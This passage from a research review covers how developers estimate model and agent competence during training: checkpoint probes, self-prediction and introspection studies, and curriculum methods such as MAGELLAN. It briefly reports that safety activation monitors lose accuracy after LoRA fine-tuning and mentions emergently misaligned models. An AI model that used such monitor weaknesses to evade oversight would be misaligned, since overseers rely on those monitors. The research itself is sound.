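Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, wanted a faster way to test checkpoints on tasks such as mathematics and code, where generating long answers is slow. Their probes use the model's activations as it processes the prompt to predict the share of attempts that would succeed, before the model writes anything. Kadavath and colleagues called this quantity P(IK). To get the training labels, Liu and colleagues had each pretraining checkpoint attempt every problem eight times.

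Their best design is a small network that runs alongside the model. Each of its layers combines the output of its previous layer with the activations of the matching layer in the large model:

probe state at layer k = layer k applied to ( probe state at layer k − 1 + Wₖ × model activations at layer k )

Here Wₖ is a learned matrix that shrinks the model's activations to the probe's size. The probe turns its final state at the last prompt token into a probability. Liu and colleagues compared this parallel probe with a LoRA adapter, simple linear probes, and a prediction from the model's loss on the prompt. The table gives AUCs for Olmo 3 7B after 800,000 steps, where a problem counts as a success if at least half of the attempts solve it.

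| Benchmark | Loss | Linear probes | LoRA adapter | Parallel probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| MBPP (code) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
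| Average | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The HumanEval figure is the least certain because the test set had only 64 problems. The first half of the model contained most of the information. A probe that read only the first 16 of the 32 layers had an average AUC of 0.77, while one that read eight had 0.70.

The parallel probe also transferred well to later checkpoints. A probe trained at step 200,000 had an average AUC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final one, about 1.2 million steps later. On Apertus, another open model with 8 billion weights, the AUC of a probe from step 400,000 fell from 0.78 to 0.74 at the last checkpoint, step 2,627,000.

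Once the probe is ready, checking a checkpoint takes about 3 minutes instead of nearly an hour. Preparing it takes 8.4 hours, mostly to generate answers for the labels, so the method saves time only after about 12 checkpoints. The saving is larger for models that reason at length. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, collecting the labels took 112 hours, but the probe was then 232 times faster than generating answers and made up that time after nine checkpoints.

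The probes are better at ranking problems than at estimating the overall success rate. Liu and colleagues damaged the 800,000-step checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights and compared the probe's average prediction with the actual success rate.

| Checkpoint | Actual success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Some noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| More noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

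The actual rate fell by about 21 percentage points, but the predicted rate fell by only 6, although the AUC was still 0.76. An engineer relying on the prediction would have noticed the drop but badly underestimated its size. Predictions for Apertus also became less accurate, with the squared error of the 400,000-step probe rising from 0.080 to 0.138 by the last checkpoint. A probe newly trained on that checkpoint had an error of 0.109. More than half of the increase came from the change in checkpoint, and the rest from the age of the probe.

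Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and success is an invariant property of the model's architecture. Their results could also be explained by a probe that has learned which kinds of problem are hard. Such a probe will keep ranking problems well as long as hard problems stay hard, just as copied confidences did on trivia. They did not test their probes on problems whose outcome changed between checkpoints, or compare the probes with the early checkpoint's own results on the same problems. Engineers who reuse a benchmark would already have those results.

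That comparison matters more if developers follow another of their suggestions and train the probe directly on the benchmark questions it will later monitor. This would probably raise the average accuracy, but it would also let the probe memorise which questions the early checkpoint could answer. Such a probe would miss the changes that the engineer wants to see.

### Why one adapter transferred and the other did not

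The two studies' results for LoRA adapters seem to conflict. Both teams trained adapters on an early checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B and tested them on the last one. Wang and colleagues' adapter kept its AUC, while the AUC of Liu and colleagues' adapter dropped almost to chance.

| | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Step 141,000 | Step 200,000 |
| Input | Question and a proposed answer | Prompt only |
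| Prediction | Whether this answer is right | Share of attempts that will succeed |
| Tasks | Short factual questions | Mathematics, code, reasoning and MMLU |
| Output | A digit, through the model's own output layer | A number, through a new output layer |
| AUC at the training checkpoint | 0.860 | 0.674 |
| AUC at the last checkpoint | 0.870 | 0.568 |

Liu and colleagues blame the changing weights, because an adapter becomes obsolete when training changes the weights it modifies. But the weights changed just as much under the adapter that transferred well, so this can't be the whole explanation.

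The output layer is a better candidate. Wang and colleagues found in early trials that using each checkpoint's own output layer, instead of carrying over a separately trained one, was crucial for forward transfer. The model's output layer changes along with the rest of its weights, so a digit that indicated high confidence early in training can still indicate it later. A separately trained layer stays fixed while its input activations change. The parallel probe also has a fixed output layer, yet it transferred well, perhaps because that layer takes the probe's own state as input rather than the model's.

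The adapter's input probably matters too. An adapter that receives a proposed answer can use the model's knowledge of the subject, so its judgments may improve as the model learns, even if the adapter itself doesn't change. Predicting success from the prompt alone is harder, especially when the answer depends on many steps of reasoning. The adapter that failed was also weaker from the start, with an average AUC of only 0.67 on the checkpoint it was trained on, so it had less predictive ability to transfer to later checkpoints.

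The first study's success was also less general than it appears from the table. Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on a single Marin checkpoint, and its AUC on later checkpoints was 0.78 for TriviaQA and 0.76 for Jeopardy, lower than copied confidences achieved. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time, for instance by giving the prompt-only adapter the model's own output layer.

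### Fixed and refitted probes

When an old probe fails, either the information it was reading has disappeared from the model or the model now represents it differently. Refitting the probe on the new checkpoint helps show which happened. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, did this during a reinforcement-learning run that rewarded Olmo 3 7B for correct code. Their prompts contained names paired with words, then some distracting text, then a request for the word paired with one of the names. They tried to read the right word from the model's activations with a linear probe.

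A probe fitted before the run and never refitted fell from 86.4% accuracy to 71.4%. Probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%, so refitting recovered about half the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the remaining half doesn't measure how much information was lost, since a linear probe can miss information that is still there. They studied a single run, and some of their data and code are not yet public. The probe detects what the prompt said, not whether the model's answer is correct, so the result is only indirect evidence about confidence.

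How well safety-monitoring probes survive a model update depends heavily on the type of update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two instruction-tuned models to detect content such as harmful requests and personal data, then updated the models in 12 ways. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%, and LoRA on top of low-precision weights in 54%. The effect also depended on what the probe detected, with large drops in 57% of cases for personal data but only 8% for requests that the model should refuse.

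A probe can still work even after heavier retraining. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests. The probes were about as accurate on versions tuned to follow instructions and on versions trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The angle between the old and new directions for harmfulness was a poor predictor of whether a probe still worked, so engineers have to test an old probe on the new model.

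In the cases Duan selected for repair, the information was still in the model but had moved. Realigning the updated model's activations with the original's fixed all 111 failing probes without any new labels. This would be an attractive way to keep a confidence estimator working, but the estimator's labels record whether the model can answer each question, and further training makes some of them false. The probes' labels stay true after an update because whether a message contains personal data, for example, doesn't depend on the model. Realignment might restore a signal that the estimator used to read, but it can't show that the signal still goes with right answers.

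Checking whether an estimator is still valid at a new checkpoint requires graded answers from that checkpoint, preferably to questions the engineer has already graded on the old one. Between 40% and 100% of the smaller Olmo 3 model's pretraining, 15% of the outcomes changed. At that rate, 1,000 questions give a contrast set of about 150 that one checkpoint answered correctly and the other didn't. The estimator's score is the share of these questions on which it gives the right answer more confidence than the wrong one, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish an estimator that scores 69% from one that copies the old confidences and scores 50%, but not from one that scores 65%.

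## Do a model's statements about itself keep up with its training?

A language model that follows instructions can answer questions about itself, such as whether it knows a fact or whether a hint changed its answer. If those answers are accurate, engineers don't need to attach a probe or an adapter. But a model usually has to be trained to describe itself, and the training examples can only come from its past behaviour. This training also changes the model, so it may go on describing an earlier version of itself, as partly happened in Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning experiment. They call this a fixed-point problem. Another round of training on new examples may not solve it, because that round can change the behaviour again.

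Putting an up-to-date record in the prompt avoids the problem, but the model has no advantage over any other reader of the record. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own measured history, its predictions about itself improved, but another model given the same history predicted the first model at least as well.

### Explanations taken from an earlier checkpoint

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's descriptions of itself keep describing an earlier version of the model. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a line such as "Hint: A", and recorded both answers. From each pair they wrote an explanation of what removing the hint would do, such as "The response would change to B". They then fine-tuned the model to give these explanations when it saw the question with the hint. The explanations used for training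 always described the starting checkpoint, however much the model changed during training.

The loss also contained a penalty for behavioural drift:

loss = error on the explanations + λ × (distance from the starting model's answers)

The penalty reduced the drift but didn't stop it, so the researchers could score each explanation twice. "Orig" is the share of explanations that match the starting checkpoint's behaviour, and "Self" is the share that match the current model's. Suppose the starting model answers A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The explanation "would change to B" then counts as correct for Orig, and "would not change" counts as correct for Self.

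With the penalty, Self was higher than Orig, although every training label came from the starting checkpoint. The same happened on two other tasks, where the researchers varied the system prompt: judging whether people who told their stories on Reddit were in the wrong, and deciding whether to refuse a request. When the starting checkpoint and the trained model called for different explanations, the trained model favoured the one that fit its current behaviour 79% of the time on the hint task, 82% on the Reddit stories and 63% on refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

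Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the starting checkpoint better than the current model. The table compares the versions on the hint task.

| Training | Answers still matching the starting model | Explanations fit better | Link between answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.20 |
| Explanations only | about 54% | Starting checkpoint | 0.53 |
| Explanations and drift penalty | about 86% | Current model | 0.89 |

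The last column comes from activation patching. The researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, one layer and position at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. A correlation of 0.89 means that copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, as one would expect if both depend on much of the same computation. The evidence is incomplete. This test used the answer given with the hint, but the explanation has to predict the answer given without it. When the researchers used the answer given without the hint, it shifted together with the explanation in only one of the two patching directions. That test was noisier, and the asymmetry remains unexplained.

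Guo and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the trained model's behaviour had become easier to describe. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on explanations of the trained model. The copy described the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the trained model itself.

### How accurate the labels have to be

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling appears when the training labels agree well enough with the model's behaviour as it changes during training. To test this, they rewrote the labels at every step so that a set percentage described the current model correctly and the rest were random wrong answers. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the explanations fitted the current model better than the starting one. When 60% or fewer were correct, the explanations fitted neither model.

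This threshold is less general than it looks. The labels in this experiment described the current model, so it's unsurprising that the explanations did too. The runs also used five times the usual learning rate, because at the usual rate even very noisy labels did little damage.

Another experiment produced coupling with labels probably well below the threshold. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which agreed with explanations of Qwen's behaviour on only 53% of questions. The drift penalty still penalised Qwen for departing from its own earlier answers. Even when all the labels came from Llama, Qwen described its own behaviour better than it reproduced the labels, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

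Two further results don't fit the proposal. Raising the learning rate made the model drift further from the checkpoint that supplied the labels, yet the advantage of Self over Orig grew. Small LoRA adapters limited the drift but didn't produce coupling. Coupling appeared only at rank 96 and above (a higher rank gives an adapter more weights). The penalty is still a useful precaution, but an engineer can't infer from low drift alone that a model's explanations are current.

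### Behaviour that changes after the lessons

Post-training usually changes many kinds of behaviour that nobody has written explanations for. Guo and colleagues imitated this by adding invented science questions to the training data, with arbitrary answers and no explanations. The model learned the answers and still correctly predicted what removing a hint would do on 90.5% of these questions, while a model that hadn't trained on them could predict its behaviour only at chance level.

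They also mixed in more ordinary data, such as chat logs, unusually warm replies and direct refusals. In all four combinations they tried, the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, and better than explanations from a model without the extra data did. In one combination, the combined training lowered scores by about 5 points on school arithmetic and almost 7 on TruthfulQA.

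In these experiments, the model learned the new behaviour and the explanations at the same time. A developer who teaches a model to describe itself and then trains it on something else needs to know whether that ability lasts without further training in it. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this. It fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of an answer, then changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning that included no self-prediction. The model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so they had shifted towards the new behaviour but were still mostly wrong.

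A model's description of itself can also change when it hasn't been trained to describe itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, after which the model described its own code as insecure. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning that made them behave badly, and as less harmful after fine-tuning that reversed the bad behavior.

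These ratings did keep up with training, but they are weak evidence that a model can observe itself. Fine-tuning that makes a model produce hostile text may also make it produce hostile text about itself, and pretraining text may link insecure code with admissions of writing it. Engineers also need much more specific information about a checkpoint than a rating of its general harmfulness, such as which tasks it will fail.

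### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. This matters during training because an observer who relies on old records will miss recent changes in the model, while a model that can use information from its current weights might not. Most of the evidence comes from models whose weights stayed fixed during the test.

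The usual method is to train two models on records of the first model's behaviour and compare how well each predicts it. In Binder and colleagues' main comparison, the first model predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and the second model did so 31.8% of the time. The first model had no such advantage on questions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and self-prediction failed on tasks with long outputs.

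Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model could predict its own behavior better than another model does simply because it is more similar to itself, without using any information that only it has. A fairer test would compare the model with a near-copy of itself.

One study tested for privileged access in 21 finished open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, some of which differed only in their random initial weights. It measured which sentence in a pair each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-copy, but they didn't. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, and similarity between models explained any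 advantage a model had in matching its own probabilities. A second experiment on predicting words gave the same result.

These models had no training in self-prediction, so the result doesn't rule out that such training creates privileged access. Later studies of models with this training have conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers or each other's. Each model predicted the other's changes as well as the other model did itself. Guo and colleagues, however, found that a trained model described itself better than a fresh copy could, even though the tasks are similar and both studies used Qwen3-8B.

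Results are also mixed for models without such training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations help predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families that gave the same answer. But Song and colleagues warn about comparisons with models this distant. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models, though it doesn't transfer easily from one task to another.

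Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even a model with privileged access to itself could be predicting its answer just by working it out internally. They argue that introspection in a strong sense would also require the model to represent its own states as states, for example as "I guessed this answer". Current evidence doesn't establish that models do this. In one of their tests, models often reported that someone had tampered with their activations when the researchers had only changed the prompt.

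Working the answer out may be enough for an engineer with an unfinished model, because the model does this with its current weights, so its prediction should change whenever the answer does. This would explain the coupling in Guo and colleagues' runs, since their question about the hint contained the whole original problem. It would also explain the failures on long outputs, because a model can't work out a long chain of reasoning before its first word. But this method is limited for judging competence, because working out an answer doesn't show whether it is right.

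### Testing what models do with their confidence

A model asked about its abilities can repeat what it has read about AI systems. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem by adapting experiments on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

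Ackerman compared these choices with the models' earlier results on the same questions. He controlled for signs of difficulty that anyone could see, such as the topic, the length of the question and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. The partial correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. When he used the spread of a model's answer probabilities instead of its earlier results, the best model reached almost 0.5. Some models delegated too rarely, even to a teammate who was always right, so their choices may understate their ability to predict their own accuracy.

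In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and must give a different one without seeing the first. To succeed, it has to predict what it answered before. Some recent models changed their answers more often in the game than after a neutral request to answer again, but the effect was modest.

Newer models did better at the Delegate Game, and the newest one tested dates from August 2025, so current models may well do even better. But the trend compares different finished models, so it doesn't show that one model's self-knowledge improves as its training continues.

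### Rewarding a model for knowing what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained the ability directly. Their method, ESMA, asks a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. It makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored best. The rewards are

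| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the chance of a right answer is p, saying "yes" earns 2p on average and saying "no" earns 1, so the model does best by saying "yes" when p is above 50%. Like the rewards for calibrated confidence, this reward gives no advantage to a model that answers wrongly on purpose and then admits ignorance.

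Park and colleagues measured the result with

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when wrong)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that says "yes" to 69% of the questions it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong has a d′ of about 1, and a model whose "yes" carries no information has a d′ of 0. Simply counting how often the "yes" or "no" was correct would be misleading. For Gemini 3 Flash that figure was 90.7%, but the model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so saying "yes" every time would have scored higher. Its d′ was 0.68.

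| Model | d′ before | d′ after ESMA | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

The improvement carried over to a format that the training never used, in which the model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. The 3-billion-weight Qwen model chose correctly between answering and declining on 78% of the questions, up from 60%. But d′ only corrects for a general tendency to say "yes" or "no", so a model that had learned which trivia questions are hard for everyone would also have a high d′.

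To rule out familiarity with the subject as an explanation, Park and colleagues taught the smallest Qwen model facts about fictional events, then applied ESMA with only ordinary trivia. On questions about the fictional events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model draws on its own knowledge, including what it learned recently.

The other reported figures make this result look fragile. After ESMA, the model's "yes" or "no" was correct on 49.0% of the fictional questions, and its answers were wrong on 48.9%. With a positive d′, these figures can be this close only if the model said "no" almost every time, so the d′ of 0.65 seems to depend on very few "yes" replies. The model also learned the fictional facts before ESMA. The experiment therefore shows at most that the skill extends to facts that weren't used in ESMA training, and doesn't show that the model would recognise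 facts it learned afterwards.

### Consistency or competence

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The prediction came from an attached linear probe and a LoRA adapter rather than from the model's words. On new topics, the correlation between predicted and actual competence averaged 0.73. The untrained models' estimates in words had a correlation of only 0.04.

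A high correlation can come from either of two signals. One is competence itself, and the other is consistency, or how strongly the model favours one option:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / highest possible entropy

A model that assigns 97% probability to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a competence of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88. If its predicted success is high, the prediction matches its consistency rather than its competence.

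On questions unlike the training data, the predictions followed consistency. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on unfamiliar medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with competence. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with competence. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, the predictions went back to following consistency. The predictions also began to follow consistency earlier in training.

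Yax and colleagues compare consistency to a first-person view, because the model reads something from its own state. They compare the more accurate predictions on familiar topics to a third-person view, because an observer with the same records could learn which kinds of question the model gets right. Their explanation is that a model has no direct access to the truth, so a firm false belief looks the same from inside as a firm true one.

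The distinction suggests that consistency would remain informative after further training, while a learned record might not. A record such as "good at subtraction, poor at ophthalmology" becomes outdated when the model studies ophthalmology. Consistency comes from the current weights, so it could rise as the model learns, but it will also rise if the model becomes confident in a mistake. The experiment can't test whether either one keeps up with training, because it used the adapters only to predict the competence of a fixed model. Applying the trained estimator to a later checkpoint and scoring it on a knowledge contrast set would show whether its estimates reflect the new knowledge or the old record.

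## How do learning agents track their own competence while they train?

An agent that chooses its own exercises has to track its competence as it trains, because it uses those estimates to decide what to practise next. Each attempt ends in success or failure, so the agent gets graded outcomes just by practising, while an engineer has to run separate tests to get them for a language model checkpoint. But the agent's outcomes cover only the tasks it chose, and they become outdated as its competence changes.

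### Learning progress

Learning progress is the change in an agent's competence on a goal over a period of practice. With P(g) as the probability of achieving goal g,

learning progress on g = P(g) after k more episodes − P(g) now

An episode is one attempt at a goal. Nobody can observe the future success rate, so most methods assume that progress will continue at its recent pace:

estimated progress on g = P(g) now − P(g) k episodes ago

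Suppose a robot arm pushes a block correctly 95% of the time, has recently improved at stacking blocks from 30% to 55%, and always fails at juggling. A robot that follows learning progress will practise stacking, because that is where it is improving, until its success rate levels off. If it always practised the hardest goal, it would keep juggling and learn nothing. Seeking out whatever is new or unpredictable can fail too, because some uncertainty is aleatoric, like the roll of a die, which stays unpredictable however long the robot watches. Even a goal of medium difficulty is a waste of time if success is stuck at 50%.

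The idea of an agent tracking its own learning goes back at least to *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), which described a controller with a model that predicts its surroundings. The controller maximised the expected improvement in the reliability of those predictions, so it sought out situations where it expected to learn something. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) applied a similar idea in developmental robotics, which is based on child development. In *The Playground Experiment*, a real robot concentrated on situations that were neither too predictable nor too unpredictable, and its activities grew more complex without anyone designing the sequence.

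Some learning agents have measured their progress in prediction. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, instead had a robot set its own goals and choose among them by its progress in reaching them. Many later methods use the absolute value of the change in competence, so that an agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. For agents that adapt quickly to a new task, *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring the change in performance after adaptation.

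### How MAGELLAN chooses what to practise

Tracking progress is easy with ten goals, but an agent with 25,000 can't regularly test itself on each one. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generalise from the goals an agent has attempted to similar ones. The agent is itself a small language model, Flan-T5 with 248 million weights, that learns by reinforcement learning in a text-based world.

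The competence estimator and the acting model share the same language model, whose original weights stay frozen, but each has its own LoRA adapter. The estimator reads the goal and a description of the scene, and a small added network turns its final activations into a probability of success.

A buffer holds the goals and outcomes of the last 5,000 episodes. The program regularly trains the estimator on this buffer with cross-entropy, drawing recent outcomes more often than old ones. After each update it saves the estimator's new weights, and it keeps the last 100 sets. Progress is then

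estimated progress on g = | estimate for g with the newest weights − estimate for g with the oldest saved weights |

Because the program saves weights instead of estimates, it can calculate a past estimate for any goal, even one the agent has never attempted.

The program picks some goals at random and the rest with a probability proportional to their estimated progress. The random share starts at 100% and falls to 20%. The table shows an invented example with four goals and a random share of 20%.

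| Goal | Estimate then | Estimate now | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Partly forgotten | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 28% |
| Mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 5% |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The estimator never reads the acting model's activations, so it can detect a change in competence only through new outcomes. This is closer to tracking the model's record from outside than to introspection.

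### The Little-Zoo experiments

Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text world in which each goal combines an instruction with a set of objects. The agent can grasp objects, water a seed to grow a plant, feed the plant to a baby herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to a baby carnivore. Many combinations are impossible, for instance because there is no water. Of the goals, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping, and about 0.1% involved carnivores, or about 30 in a set of 25,000.

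All four baselines use absolute learning progress (ALP). They differ in where the outcomes come from and in whether they use expert knowledge (EK) to group the goals.

| | Separate tests | Outcomes of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Each goal on its own | Eval-ALP | Online-ALP |
| Groups made by experts | EK-Eval-ALP | EK-Online-ALP |

Gaven and colleagues measured estimation error by training agents for 50,000 episodes on sets of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals, using the tests on expert groups as the reference. MAGELLAN's error was similar to that of the methods with expert groups and lower than Online-ALP's. MAGELLAN needed no test episodes, while the reference used about 10,000 for every 1,000 training episodes.

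The MAGELLAN paper also concludes that its method matches Eval-ALP, which tests every goal, but that comparison is weaker. Running Eval-ALP would have taken too much computation, so the paper assumes that its error would be zero. It also averages MAGELLAN's estimates within each group of goals before calculating the error, so mistakes about individual goals could cancel out.

In the next experiment, each method chose from 25,000 goals over 500,000 episodes. Among the methods that didn't rely on experts to group the goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success on every type of possible goal. Online-ALP mostly returned to goals it had already practised and never mastered the carnivore goals. EK-Online-ALP learned faster than MAGELLAN, but experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which made them easy to avoid.

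The researchers then compared estimated and actual success on goals not in the training set. The table gives the average error over training.

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Online-ALP | EK-Online-ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Online-ALP scores perfectly on carnivores only because it gives every unseen goal a competence of 0 and its agent never learned to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN's agent did learn to grow them, but its estimator overestimated how well that skill would carry over to new scenes.

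When the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training, generalisation helped only if the agent was making progress at the time. If it was making progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN continued with similar goals from the new set and did about as well as the method with expert groups. If it was making no progress on anything, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalise from, and the agent reached learnable goals sooner with the expert groups.

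The separate adapter also mattered. When the estimator read the original language model's activations, with no adapter of its own, the agent got no further than growing plants. In two versions where the estimator used the acting model's adapter, the agent got as far as herbivores. Direct access to the acting model's activations was therefore no advantage here, though this result comes from one small model in one simple, fully predictable world.

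People still made many of the decisions, including how far back an agent looked when measuring its progress and how that progress determined what it practiced. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that fixed rules of this kind can stop working as an agent becomes more capable. They consider Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, a step forward because it tracks its own skills and plans what to learn next, though it can't change how it learns.

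### Stale outcomes and neglected goals

The outcomes in a buffer come from earlier versions of the agent. If success on a goal rises steadily from 20% to 60% while the buffer fills, the average success rate in the buffer is 40%. Giving recent outcomes more weight, as MAGELLAN does, raises the estimate to about 47%, still well below the current 60%.

A shorter buffer is more up to date but noisier, and taking the absolute difference turns noise into apparent progress. Online-ALP compares the last 50 outcomes on a goal with the 50 before them. If the true success rate stays at 50%, the two averages still typically differ by about 0.08. At a constant 95% the difference is about 0.03, and on an impossible goal it is zero. Noise therefore makes the agent practise medium-difficulty goals more, even when it has stopped learning from them.

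Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What to Practice Next?*, deal with stale data by periodically discarding it. Their agents improve by extracting reusable lessons from past attempts. The program estimates several abilities at once, using an extension of the item response theory that other researchers apply to checkpoints. It then favours tasks predicted to raise these estimates, especially for weak abilities, and regularly restarts the model that makes the predictions. Average success on new tasks was higher than with random selection in all six combinations of agent and benchmark, by 1.5 to 13.2 percentage points on household tasks and 0.9 to 3.1 on web shopping. Using a sliding window of recent data instead of restarts worked about as well.

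A rise in estimated ability may not be real progress, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent succeeds at a kind of task it has rarely tried, the estimate goes up even if the agent could have done it all along.

Estimates for neglected goals can also become outdated. When an agent keeps a separate record for each goal, an estimate changes only when the agent attempts that goal. Suppose the estimate for growing a lion is 0 because early attempts failed. The agent has since learned to grow a cow, which may have made it able to grow a lion, but the record still shows no progress. The agent therefore doesn't choose the lion and gets no new outcome to correct the estimate.

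The usual remedy is to practise randomly chosen goals, but when there are many goals, each gets few attempts. If 20% of 500,000 episodes are random, each of 25,000 goals gets about four random attempts in the whole run. An estimator that generalises makes better use of these attempts, because success on a goal involving a lion also raises its estimates for similar goals.

Generalisation can also go wrong if the estimator treats a learnable goal as similar to impossible ones. In one shared-adapter version of MAGELLAN, the estimator classified carnivore goals as impossible and the agent never mastered them. It is hard to say which caused the other, since an agent that never succeeds at a goal produces no data that would help the estimator distinguish it from an impossible one.

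When an agent chooses goals by learning progress, the change in its estimated competence over time, its choices correct some errors and preserve others. If an error makes progress on a goal look too high, the agent practises that goal and collects the outcomes that will correct the error. If an error makes progress look like zero, the agent avoids the goal and the error can last. If the earlier and current estimates are both 0.3 too high, the error cancels out in the difference and doesn't affect the choice. An agent can therefore choose its practice well even if its competence estimates are wrong.

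### Goals that help with other goals

Even a perfect estimate of progress can lead an agent to the wrong goal. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, show that practising the goal with the highest expected progress is the best choice under three conditions: all goals are equally important, practice on one doesn't immediately affect the others, and it doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. Otherwise the value of practising a goal m is

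value = importance of m × progress on m + immediate effect on other goals, weighted by importance + effect on later learning

The last two terms are rarely zero for a neural network that uses the same weights for every goal. Past progress also doesn't help the agent choose among goals it has never achieved, although it may be close to achieving some of them.

Before training their agent, Pappalardo and colleagues asked a large language model which goals would help the agent achieve others, and which skills would show that it was ready for a new goal. If placing a furnace depends equally on two skills, and the agent's success rates on them are 0.8 and 0.4, its readiness score for placing a furnace is the average, 0.6, even if it has never placed one.

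The experiments used 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game. In the first experiment, only one target goal counted, but the agent could practise the others as preparation. The table gives success rates on three of the four targets after about 1.5 billion steps.

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
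| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

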